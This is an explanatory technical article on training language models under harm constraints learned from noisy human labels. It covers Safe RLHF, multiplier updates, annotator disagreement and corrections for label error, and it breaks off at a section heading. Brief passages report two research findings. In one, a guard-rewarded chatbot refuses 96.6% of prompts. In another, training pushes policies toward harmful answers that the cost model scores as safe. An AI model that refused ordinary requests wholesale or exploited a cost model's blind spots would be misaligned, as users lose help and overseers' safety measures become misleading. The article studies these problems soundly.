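# What satisfying a safety constraint guarantees when the constraint was learned from noisy human labels

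## Safety as a constraint with a learned cost

In AI training, a safety constraint requires some measure of harm to stay at or below a fixed number while training makes the system as useful as possible. The idea comes from constrained optimisation and from safe reinforcement learning, the branch of trial-and-error training that deals with such requirements. In robotics, an engineer can often define the harm measure directly, for instance as a count of collisions. Nobody has such a formula for a chatbot's answers, so developers collect human judgements of harm and train a second model to imitate them. The constraint then applies to the second model's scores.

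Four terms recur throughout the subject. The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reward is a number for how useful a response is, and the cost is a number for how harmful it is. The limit is the number that the cost must not exceed; papers also call it the threshold or the budget. The problem is then to

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ limit,

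where "expected" means averaged over the prompts that come in and the responses that the policy gives. A policy that satisfies the constraint is feasible. Work on language models usually adds a term to the objective that charges the policy for drifting away from the reference policy, the one that training starts from. This keeps the language fluent and restrains training from chasing mistakes in the reward.

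### How a multiplier enforces the limit

Gradient training pushes a single number up, and the constrained problem has two numbers in it. The usual remedy is the Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight written λ, which joins them into one score:

reward − λ × (cost − limit).

Training then alternates. It improves the policy for a while with λ held still, measures the average cost of the new policy, and corrects λ:

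new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − limit), or zero if that comes out negative.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer A is detailed and somewhat dangerous, with reward 3 and cost 2. Answer B is cautious and partial, with reward 1 and cost −1. The cost limit is 0, λ is 0.5 and the step size is 0.2. At this λ, A scores 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 and B scores 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so training favours A. The current policy gives A 70% of the time, so its average cost of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 is over the limit. The correction raises λ to 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.72. A then scores 1.56 and B scores 1.72, so training favours B. If the average cost had been under the limit, λ would have fallen and usefulness would have counted for more.

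*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining entirely by using a formula for the policy this process should converge to. For any fixed λ, the best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one, where β is the weight on staying close to the reference policy. As λ rises, the average cost of this best policy falls or stays level, so a binary search finds the right λ. In the example above, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the search ends near λ = 0.90. The policy then gives A one time in three, and its average cost is exactly 0. A limit on the average still allows some harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues call the resulting λ "a shadow price for harmfulness",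 meaning the amount of reward worth giving up to reduce cost by one unit. The argument requires at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, because otherwise λ can increase forever.

### Why not just subtract a penalty?

Many developers skip the corrections, pick a weight such as 2, and train on reward − 2 × cost. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong default whenever the requirement is not negotiable.

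Part of their case is a mathematical example in which cos x must be minimised for x between 0 and π/2 while sin x stays at or below some level, say 0.5. The answer is x ≈ 0.52. Minimising cos x plus a fixed weight times sin x never gives this answer. If the weight is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and if it is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is well below the limit but cos x is at its largest. An adjustable multiplier can reach the answer, but it needs extra damping because the plain update shown earlier fails to converge on this problem.

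That carries over to language models less than it first appears. If the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, some fixed weight gives the same solution as the constraint (0.90 in the example above). A real network cannot represent every distribution, so this holds only approximately in practice. The bigger problem is that nobody knows the right weight beforehand. In a small classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The multiplier method hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes taken from the same grid. The researchers concede that a finer sweep might well have found a weight that works.

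Their remaining reason is accountability. Somebody can check whether the finished system meets a limit, and loosening the limit is visible. Lowering a penalty weight also loosens the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also list cases where a penalty works better than a constraint, including proxy quantities with no clear threshold. A harm score learned from human judgements is a proxy, so checking that it stays within a limit is useful only to the extent that the score tracks actual harm. They add that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new data, and that using a penalty instead does not fix this.

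### Turning comparisons into scores

People find it hard to rate the harm of a text on a numerical scale, and easier to say which of two texts is worse. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts such comparisons into scores. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the chance of one item winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

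probability that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. In language-model training, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and response, so it can also score responses that nobody compared. The network is a reward model if annotators chose the more helpful response in each comparison, and a cost model if they chose the more harmful one.

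The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A higher reward is still better after such a shift, but a constraint such as "cost at most 0" has no meaning until something fixes where 0 is. Comparisons alone can show that one response is worse than another, but not that either is harmful.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, is the founding example of training a language model under a learned harm constraint. It combined safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which until then had normally trained a chatbot on one reward model fitted to one kind of preference.

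The annotation scheme, which comes from a sister project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), separates helpfulness from harmlessness. An annotator first checks a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, self-harm and financial crime, and marks the pair safe only if it raises no risk in any of them. The annotator then ranks several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A thorough recipe for methamphetamine ranks high for helpfulness and at the bottom for harmlessness. With a single ranking, annotators would have had to decide for themselves how much danger a good answer may carry. Annotators also agreed somewhat more when the rankings were separate.

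Dai and colleagues trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model also needed a zero point, which they set using the safe and unsafe labels. They imagined a borderline response with a cost of exactly 0, then treated each "unsafe" label as a comparison in which the labelled response has the higher cost and each "safe" label as one in which it has the lower cost. Suppose the cost model gives 1.5 to a response labelled unsafe and −0.5 to one labelled safe, and the annotator ranked the unsafe one as more harmful. The model then assigns a probability of 88% to that ranking, 82% to the "unsafe" label and 62% to the "safe" label. Further training pushes the two scores apart, and it pushes hardest on the −0.5 because the "safe" label fits worst.

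They would have liked every single response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average. Training then alternated between policy updates, made with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, and multiplier updates based on a running average of recent cost scores. Their update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ above zero:

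ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit).

In the first round, λ started at 1, the step size α was 0.01, and the limit was 0, so an average cost of 5 would have raised λ to about 1.05.

The researchers ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's first LLaMA model. In each round, the current policy wrote three to six responses per prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before training the policy. Each round used the previous round's result as its reference policy. From the second round on, members of the team also searched by hand for prompts that made the latest policy respond unsafely, and added them to the prompt set. The researchers lowered the limit from 0 to −3 for the last two rounds.

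Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to a set of evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Helpfulness also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, based on human comparisons. The starting rate depends in part on the choice of model, since the team picked Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. The drop is still large, and it was measured with human labels rather than the cost model's own scores.

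The cost models behind this result were far from perfect. On test data, their agreement with the annotators was as follows.

| Cost model | Picks the more harmful of two responses | Classifies a response as safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified, data from all rounds | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The cost model and the annotators disagreed about which response was worse in about one pair out of four, compared with the one in two expected from guessing. Classification accuracy dropped by 11 points in the round that introduced the hand-made attacks. The test data changed along with the models, so the drop may reflect harder cases rather than a worse model. Either way, the multiplier depended on a cost model that misclassified roughly one response in seven in the later rounds.

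Dai and colleagues also compared their method with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than those from the adjustable multiplier. The researchers tested no weight between 2 and 5, so the comparison shows that a good fixed weight is hard to find but doesn't settle whether one exists.

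### What came after

These numbers describe a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the team noted that its work predated Llama 2. The formulation has lasted much longer than the model, and much of the later research made it need less compute or train more stably. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the learned reward and cost but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparison data as if it were a classifier. They also measured the first-round Safe RLHF policy and found an average learned cost of −11.64 against a limit of 0, with an average reward of only 0.39. Their own policy had a cost of −0.58 and a reward of 4.26, but it started from the newer Llama 2, so the gain cannot be attributed entirely to the method. The cost of −11.64 shows that the multiplier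 in a real run can stop well away from the balance that theory predicts, in this case on the cautious side.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of models to train from three to two and prove bounds on how far the result can violate the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the plain average with a requirement that must hold with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) extends the constrained version to several preference dimensions. Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the calibrated multiplier when choosing among its responses. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement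 Learning* (2026) still uses the original cost model, in the version the Peking group released, to measure harm.

Learned judges of harm are also used in current practice, mostly without an explicit limit, and some supply a training signal. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses as its safety reward the probability that a guard model, a classifier for harmful text, assigns to the word "safe". *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) takes its safety reward from a guard model called Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says that this guard was trained on 1.19 million examples, labelled partly by people and partly by other models. In the report's experiments, a small chatbot rewarded only for the guard's approval refused 96.6% of the test prompts, and a separate judge rated 99.7% of its responses safe. Adding a helpfulness score and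 a penalty for refusals reduced refusals to 5.3%. Two independent judges then rated 86.5% and 98.1% of the responses safe, so the same policy's measured harm rate was 13.5% or 1.9%, depending on the judge.

Other classifiers guard systems in live use. Those around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 pass flagged requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they sometimes miss dangerous content, and the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably benign. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal tool trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on the company's content policies.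 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced classifiers that check a model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. These systems block or divert individual actions, whereas a training constraint shapes the policy being trained, but both depend on a learned judgement being right.

### Three different costs

So far "cost" has stood for several things at once, and they need separate names.

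The true cost is the harm that the developer wants to limit, which nobody observes directly. The labelled cost is the harm that human annotators would report if they labelled every response. They label only a sample, so most of this cost is also unobserved, but more labelling can reveal more of it. The learned cost is the cost model's score, which takes very little compute to obtain for any response. Only the learned cost affects the multiplier.

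An answer about medicines might leave out one dangerous combination. Its true cost is high, but an annotator without medical training sees a polite, well-organised reply and marks it safe, so the labelled cost is low. A cost model trained on many such labels also gives it a low score. The gap between true and labelled cost is label error, and more labels from the same annotators would only repeat the mistake. A slang insult that any annotator would recognise, but that hardly appears in the training data, can be labelled correctly and still get too low a learned cost. This gap between labelled and learned cost is model error, and more labels could shrink it. Both examples are missed harm, a harmful response that counts as safe. A harmless response that counts as harmful is a false alarm.

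Papers often merge two of these costs. Du and colleagues, for example, assume that the labelled cost and the true cost are the same. They define an unknown cost function as the one that generates the annotators' comparisons, and they also take it to describe how harmful a response is. They do distinguish this function from the one they learn, which is more careful than most papers.

Safe RLHF used the learned cost to train the model, and the share of responses labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on one set of prompts. This is good evidence that lowering the learned cost also lowered the labelled cost, but the measurement does not count harm that the annotators would overlook.

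A developer who finishes such a training run knows that the policy satisfies the constraint under the learned cost, at least on the sample of responses used to compute the average. This does not guarantee that the average true cost is within the limit, because the two costs differ on some responses. High overall accuracy in the cost model is not enough to guarantee it either, because training changes which responses the policy gives. It makes responses with a high reward and a low learned cost more common, including useful but harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

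## Errors and disagreement in human safety labels

A cost model learns what counts as harm from human labels, so mistakes in the labels pass into the constraint. Researchers often use "noise" to mean random slips, systematic errors and disagreement alike, but collecting more labels helps with only some of these.

A random slip happens when an annotator misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button. The response has a correct label that the annotator would normally give, so collecting labels from several annotators and taking the majority reduces these errors. If each annotator independently mislabels a response 10% of the time, the majority of three annotators is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five is wrong 0.9% of the time.

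In a systematic error, a correct label still exists, but annotators regularly miss it. Suppose 70% of annotators would overlook the dangerous drug combination in the earlier example. A majority vote of three annotators is then wrong 78% of the time, and a majority vote of a hundred is almost always wrong. Correcting the error takes a pharmacist, better instructions, or evidence of what happened to people who followed the advice.

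People can also understand a response and still disagree about whether it is harmful, as they might over a crude joke about religion. More labels give a better estimate of how opinion divides, perhaps 60 to 40, but they can't settle whether the joke is harmful. A response has a single true label only once somebody has chosen a rule for deciding it, and the true cost depends on that rule. The rule could be the majority view, an expert's reading of a written policy, or the view of the people the joke is about.

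The labels alone rarely show which problem is present, since a two-to-one vote looks the same whatever caused it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer the causes from the labels. For each annotator, they fitted a small set of rules that predicts the person's labels from the content of a conversation, then compared those rules with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot answered safely. Their task was to judge only the chatbot, so this is a systematic false alarm that clearer instructions could fix. Others marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The instructions did not settle whether that was acceptable, so the written policy needed revision. Oesterling and colleagues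 acknowledge that an unclear policy is hard to distinguish from a real difference in values, because clarifying the policy usually means taking a side.

### How far annotators agree

In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed with one another on 66.53% of safety judgements and 69.00% of helpfulness judgements. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single judgement combining the two, agreement fell to 61.65%. The researchers spot-checked a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the combined ones. Separating the questions seems to remove some confusion, but the 66.53% agreement on safety is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

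Annotator errors can also lower the cost model's measured accuracy. If these errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, agreement of 66.53% between annotators would mean that each annotator gives the underlying answer about 79% of the time. Even a perfect cost model would then match one annotator's rankings only about 79% of the time. The Safe RLHF cost models scored 74% to 76% in the three rounds, so much of their apparent error may have been noise in the test labels.

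Annotators agree more often on yes-or-no safety labels than on rankings. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, where each question and answer received 3.34 annotations on average, Ji and colleagues report 81.68% agreement on whether a question-answer pair is safe and 60.91% on which of two responses is less harmful. Annotators had to rank safe responses above unsafe ones, so much of the additional disagreement over rankings probably concerns responses with the same safety label. The labels that set the zero point of the cost scale are therefore more consistent than the rankings that order responses on either side of it.

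Agreement percentages become misleading when harm is rare. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had two people judge whether each of 1,050 chatbot responses complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.57% of the responses, but one called 161 harmful and the other 103. These totals imply the following breakdown.

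| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 93 | 68 |
| First annotator: harmless | 10 | 879 |

Most of the agreement comes from the 879 responses that neither annotator flagged. A third annotator who labeled every response harmless without reading it would have agreed with the second annotator 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Two people flagging at random, at the same rates as these annotators, would agree on 78% of the responses, which gives a kappa of 0.664. The measured harm rate is more worrying for a constraint. It is 15.3% according to the first annotator and 9.8% according to the second.

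Mishra and colleagues then used a language model to label all of their roughly 42,000 responses. On the shared sample, the model flagged 163 responses and agreed with the first annotator 95.43% of the time, more often than the two annotators agreed with each other. Using the model as the judge therefore amounts to adopting the first annotator's standard, and using a different model might have meant adopting a different one. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them.

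Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to show whether groups of people rate differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. After dropping 19 careless raters, they had 104 ratings for each conversation. They also had labels from in-house safety experts, with each label verified by a pool of five. The experts and the crowd majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations: in 30% only the experts saw a safety problem, and in 4% only the majority did.

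Random mistakes can't explain a gap that large, because they nearly cancel out over 104 people. Either the crowd regularly misses something or the experts apply a stricter standard, and probably both. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they know the policy better, but that doesn't make them better judges of what ordinary users find harmful. A developer who sets a limit on harm has to decide whether it applies to the crowd's rate or the experts' rate.

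Oesterling and colleagues compared how different groups of raters judged the same conversations. In one, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied warmly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, but raters with less education considered it safe. The largest groups in the pool were closest to the overall majority vote, so a model trained on that vote learns less about what smaller groups object to. The researchers claim no causal link between identity and judgement. They also include the 19 of the 123 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped, so some of the patterns may reflect careless rating.

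In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that disagreement among raters follows patterns. They asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts written to be moderately or fairly harmful, such as a question about which objects academic papers mention most often in cases of self-harm. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues conclude that this disagreement is not simply noise, which is true of part of it. The raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, compared with 27.3% for the content of the prompts. The remaining variation could come from individual opinion, different uses of the scale, or mistakes. The researchers chose borderline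 prompts, so agreement on everyday requests should be higher.

Labels can be useful even when annotators agree only moderately. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes new human labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Kappa was only 0.55 on these difficult cases, yet a classifier trained on the new labels learned more than one trained on the original labels, with everything else kept fixed.

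### From flagged harm to true harm

Suppose that somebody has settled on a rule, so that every response is either harmful or harmless. Let p be the share of a policy's responses that are truly harmful, and q the share that annotators flag. Annotators flag a fraction a of the harmless responses, the false-alarm rate, and pass a fraction m of the harmful ones, the missed-harm rate. Then

q = a(1 − p) + (1 − m)p.

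If annotators flag a = 5% of harmless responses and miss m = 20% of harmful ones, a true limit of 1% harmful responses corresponds to a limit of 5.75% flagged responses. Out of 10,000 responses from a policy exactly at the true limit, 100 are harmful and annotators flag 80 of them. They also flag 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a total of 575.

A developer who ignores label errors would set the limit on the flagged rate at 1%. At these error rates, even a policy that never did harm would have a flagged rate of 5% and fail. It could pass only by avoiding harmless responses that tend to draw false alarms, such as an answer about the history of poisons. The resulting policy may well be safe, but avoiding those responses makes it less useful without preventing any harm.

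Without false alarms, the flagged rate instead understates harm. With a = 0 and m still at 20%, a flagged rate of 1% means a true rate of 1%/0.8 = 1.25%, so a policy that satisfies the constraint under the labelled cost violates it under the true cost. In general, the flagged rate overstates harm when false alarms outnumber missed harms and understates it when there are fewer false alarms than missed harms. When harm is rare, even a small false-alarm rate is enough to make the flagged rate too high.

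Solving for p gives a corrected estimate of the true rate, provided that a and m add up to less than 1:

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − m).

This calculation is only as accurate as its values for the false-alarm rate a and the missed-harm rate m, and when harm is rare, it is very sensitive to a. If a is really 4% rather than 5%, a flagged rate of 5.75% corresponds to a true harm rate of 2.3%, more than twice the limit. An error in m matters less here, since an m of 30% instead of 20% would raise the true harm rate only to 1.15%.

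Measuring a and m requires first deciding whose labels count as the truth, as the disagreement between Mishra and colleagues' annotators shows. If the first annotator's judgement defines harm, the second has a missed-harm rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. If the second annotator's judgement defines it, the first has a missed-harm rate of 9.7% and a false-alarm rate of 7.2%.

Even well-measured values of a and m can go out of date, because they are averages over a particular policy's responses. Suppose annotators miss 5% of blunt harm and 80% of subtle harm, and four in five harmful responses are blunt. The missed-harm rate is then 20%. If training removes all the blunt harmful responses, the rate rises to 80%, although the annotators have not changed. Total harm has fallen, but a developer who still assumes a 20% rate would underestimate the remaining harm by a factor of four.

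A change in the false-alarm rate can be worse. Suppose the developer has raised the flagged limit to 5.75%, and the policy then learns to avoid most of the harmless topics that draw false alarms, so that a falls from 5% to 1%. A flagged rate of 5.75% now corresponds to true harm of about 6%, because the allowance meant for false alarms now permits actual harm. Any such correction needs new estimates of a and m on the trained policy.

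### Adjusting a constraint for noisy labels

Statisticians worked out similar corrections before anyone applied them to chatbots. In fair classification, for example, a lender might require that a model's approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 10 percentage points. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) shows that even when some records list the wrong gender, this requirement can still hold exactly if the lender changes the limit it applies to the recorded genders.

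Say that the model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, that 10% of the people recorded as women are men, and that 20% of those recorded as men are women. The approval rate is then 51% for recorded women and 58% for recorded men. Mixing the groups has shrunk the gap from 10 points to 7. With α and β for the two shares of wrong records, Lamy and colleagues prove that

true gap ≤ τ exactly when recorded gap ≤ τ(1 − α − β).

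The limit on the recorded gap therefore has to be 7 points. The correction tightens the limit here because mixed-up records hide some of the gap between groups. In the harm example, it loosened the limit because false alarms raise the recorded rate of a rare harm. In both cases, errors weaken the signal, which disappears when the two error rates add up to 1.

The theorem assumes that people whose group is recorded wrongly are typical of their true group. If the women recorded as men mostly have high incomes, the simple mixing no longer describes the data. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. The paper proves that if the records leave the group sizes unchanged and misplace at most 5% of a group's members, a model that meets a constraint on rates for the recorded group can violate it for the true group by at most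 5 percentage points.

The same worst-case reasoning applies to harm, since the flagged and true rates can differ by no more than the share of wrong labels. In the example with 10,000 responses, annotators made 495 false alarms and missed 20 harms, so 5.15% of the labels were wrong. A flagged rate of 1% would guarantee only that true harm is at most 6.15%. Wang and colleagues also train models to satisfy the constraint for every true grouping consistent with the records, which guarantees the real requirement but can be very conservative. With a 1% limit on harm and up to 5.15% of labels wrong, no policy could pass such a test, because true harm could be as high as 5.15% even if no responses were flagged.

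Neyman-Pearson classification limits the rate of the more serious error and makes the other error as rare as possible. For example, a harm classifier could be allowed to miss at most 5% of harmful responses while raising as few false alarms as it can. Developers usually choose the classifier's cut-off by checking how many of the examples labelled harmful it catches. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if some of those labels are wrong.

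The classifier still keeps within the limit on missed harm, and misses even less than the limit allows. One of the paper's simulated examples, restated in terms of harm, shows why. Harmful responses have scores centred on 0 and harmless ones have scores centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Of the examples labelled harmful, 15% are really harmless. These mislabelled examples tend to score higher, so the classifier must flag everything below 2.52 to catch 95% of the examples labelled harmful. That misses only 0.6% of the truly harmful responses, but it flags about 70% of the harmless ones. With correct labels, a cut-off of 1.64 would have met the 5% limit and flagged about 36% of the harmless responses.

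Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating the gap between the apparent and the real miss rate. Let u be the share of examples labelled harmful that really are harmful, and v the share of examples labelled harmless that are in fact harmful. The gap is

(1 − u)/(u − v) × (flagged share of examples labelled harmful − flagged share of examples labelled harmless).

In the example, u is 0.85, v is 0.15, and the classifier flags 95% of one pile and 74% of the other. The formula gives a gap of 4.4 points between the apparent and true miss rates. Subtracting that gap from the apparent rate of 5% recovers the true rate of 0.6%. Everything in the formula except u and v comes from the noisy data.

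The correction loosens the cut-off, so u and v have to err towards underestimating the noise, since an overestimate loosens it too far. Yao and colleagues found that even estimates that are right on average fail to keep the limit with the required probability, and they ask domain experts for deliberately low estimates instead. Lamy and colleagues' correction tightens the limit, so it is safer to overestimate the noise there, because an underestimate leaves the limit too loose.

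Under this result, ignoring the noise is merely wasteful as long as annotators are equally likely to mislabel any harmful response. Random slips roughly meet this condition, but systematic errors do not. If annotators always pass a certain kind of subtle harm, no examples of it are labelled harmful, and a classifier can miss every instance while appearing to catch 95% of all harm.

### One label for many steps

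In driving or robotics, a single judgement often covers a long sequence of actions, since labelling every fraction of a second is tedious. This creates label noise even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, because safe actions can share a label with unsafe ones. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies this problem using a method called reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches a whole run, which the method divides into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The cost model must then infer which steps were unsafe.

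RLSF copies a segment's label onto every step in it and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. A more obvious approach would be to predict how likely each step is to be safe and multiply these probabilities to get the chance that the whole segment is safe. But for long segments the product gets close to zero, which makes training unstable. For example, a thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe have only a 0.004% chance of all being safe.

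When every step copies its segment's label, an unsafe step is always labeled "unsafe", because one unsafe step makes the whole segment unsafe, but a safe step can get either label, depending on the rest of its segment. With enough data, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is safe approaches the share of its appearances that were in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if that share is below half and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a stretch of road just before a tempting place to overtake appears in 40 safe segments and 60 unsafe ones. Driving there is harmless, but the estimate is 40%, so the learned cost is 1.

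The learned cost contains false alarms but no missed harm, so it can only overstate the true cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is reliable and the feedback covers every situation, any policy within the limit under the learned cost is also within it under the true cost. The overstatement makes policies too cautious. Shorter segments reduce this excess caution, but it is certain to vanish only when the evaluator labels every step.

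A developer who knew the size of the overstatement could add it to the limit without reducing safety. Because the size is unknown, Chirra and colleagues add a guessed amount, δ. Larger values of δ improved performance in a simulated task with a car driving in a circle, but the guarantee holds only while δ is no larger than the actual overstatement, which depends on the policy. Raising a flagged limit from 1% to 5.75% to allow for false alarms carries the same risk.

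The experiments tested RLSF, without this adjustment, on 11 standard simulated tasks. The evaluator gave one label per episode in seven tasks and labelled every step in the other four because the obstacles were small and contact with them was brief. In seven of the 11 tasks, RLSF reached about 80% or more of the performance of the best run that knew the true cost. Safety was good overall, but in one task where the limit was zero, violations occurred on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the best run with the true cost. A neural network trained on finite feedback evidently does not fully meet the conditions in the proof.

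In these experiments, a script that knew the true cost supplied all the feedback, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that people would be less reliable. With human evaluators, the method can again miss harm, because an evaluator who overlooks a dangerous step marks the whole segment safe, and the method then gives the dangerous step the same label. Occasional mistakes have little effect, since a step's learned cost drops to 0 only if it is labeled "safe" in at least half of its appearances. But if evaluators regularly fail to notice a hazard, and nothing else in those segments looks unsafe to them, its learned cost is 0 no matter how many segments they label.

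## How a cost score becomes a limit

A constraint compares the cost model's average score with a threshold, such as 0. The threshold is meaningful only if it marks a definite level of harm and the average reflects the harm the developer cares about. Training the cost model on comparisons does not guarantee either condition.

### What comparisons leave open

Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same when every score rises by the same amount. They also stay the same when the amount differs from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. If c(x, A) is the cost of response A to prompt x, then for any function f of the prompt

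[c(x, A) + f(x)] − [c(x, B) + f(x)] = c(x, A) − c(x, B).

Suppose two prompts have two responses each. Subtracting 3 from the scores on the first prompt and adding 4 to the scores on the second gives the following.

| | Original scores | Shifted scores | Chance that the first response ranks as more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 and 1 | −1 and −2 | 73% |
| Prompt 2 | −1 and −3 | 3 and 1 | 88% |
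| Average of all four | −0.25 | 0.25 | |

If a policy gives all four responses equally often, it satisfies "average cost at most 0" under the original scores but violates it under the shifted ones. Both sets fit the annotators' comparisons equally well, and more comparisons would not help to choose between them.

Comparisons also leave f(x) undetermined in a reward model, but this is harmless because the policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, and f(x) adds the same amount to all of them. In a cost model, f(x) shifts the average cost of every policy by the same amount, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. This has the same effect as moving the limit by an unknown distance, but it cancels out when two policies are compared. Comparisons alone can therefore support the requirement "on average at least 10 below the reference policy on the same prompts", but not "at most 0".

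Some later work still uses numerical limits. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe training their cost model with the standard comparison loss and then set a limit of −10. They also write that they follow Safe RLHF's procedure, which uses safe and unsafe labels as well, so it is unclear whether anything fixed the zero point on their cost scale. The limit makes sense either way, because they chose it after finding that the reference policy's average cost was about 0, but their counts of "safe" responses depend on where the zero lies.

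### Anchoring the zero

Dai and colleagues imagined a borderline response that has a cost of 0 for every prompt. The probability of an "unsafe" label is then σ(c), so f(x) can no longer be added to c without changing that probability.

The labels also give the numbers a meaning. If a share u of annotators would call a response unsafe, the labels on their own fit best when

c = ln(u/(1 − u)).

A cost of 0 then means that half of the annotators would object, a cost of 2.2 means that nine in ten would, and a cost of −3 means that about one in twenty would. Zero therefore describes the annotators' judgments, and nobody has chosen it as the level of harm to tolerate.

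Safe RLHF also assumes that labels and rankings fit on one scale. If 90% of annotators call one response unsafe and 10% call another unsafe, their costs are 2.2 and −2.2, and the model predicts that annotators will rank the first as less safe 98.8% of the time. Annotators in BeaverTails were much less consistent in ranking than in labelling. When rankings are noisier than the labels imply, the fitted costs are a compromise between the labels and the rankings.

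The formula gives a score of minus infinity to a response that everybody calls safe. In practice, the score stops falling when training ends or when a penalty on large scores holds it back. Dai and colleagues used no such penalty in the first round and a small one, 0.01 times the squared score, in the later rounds. Training settings therefore partly determine how far below zero a plainly harmless answer scores, and those scores enter the average too.

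### Can comparisons push a safe response above zero?

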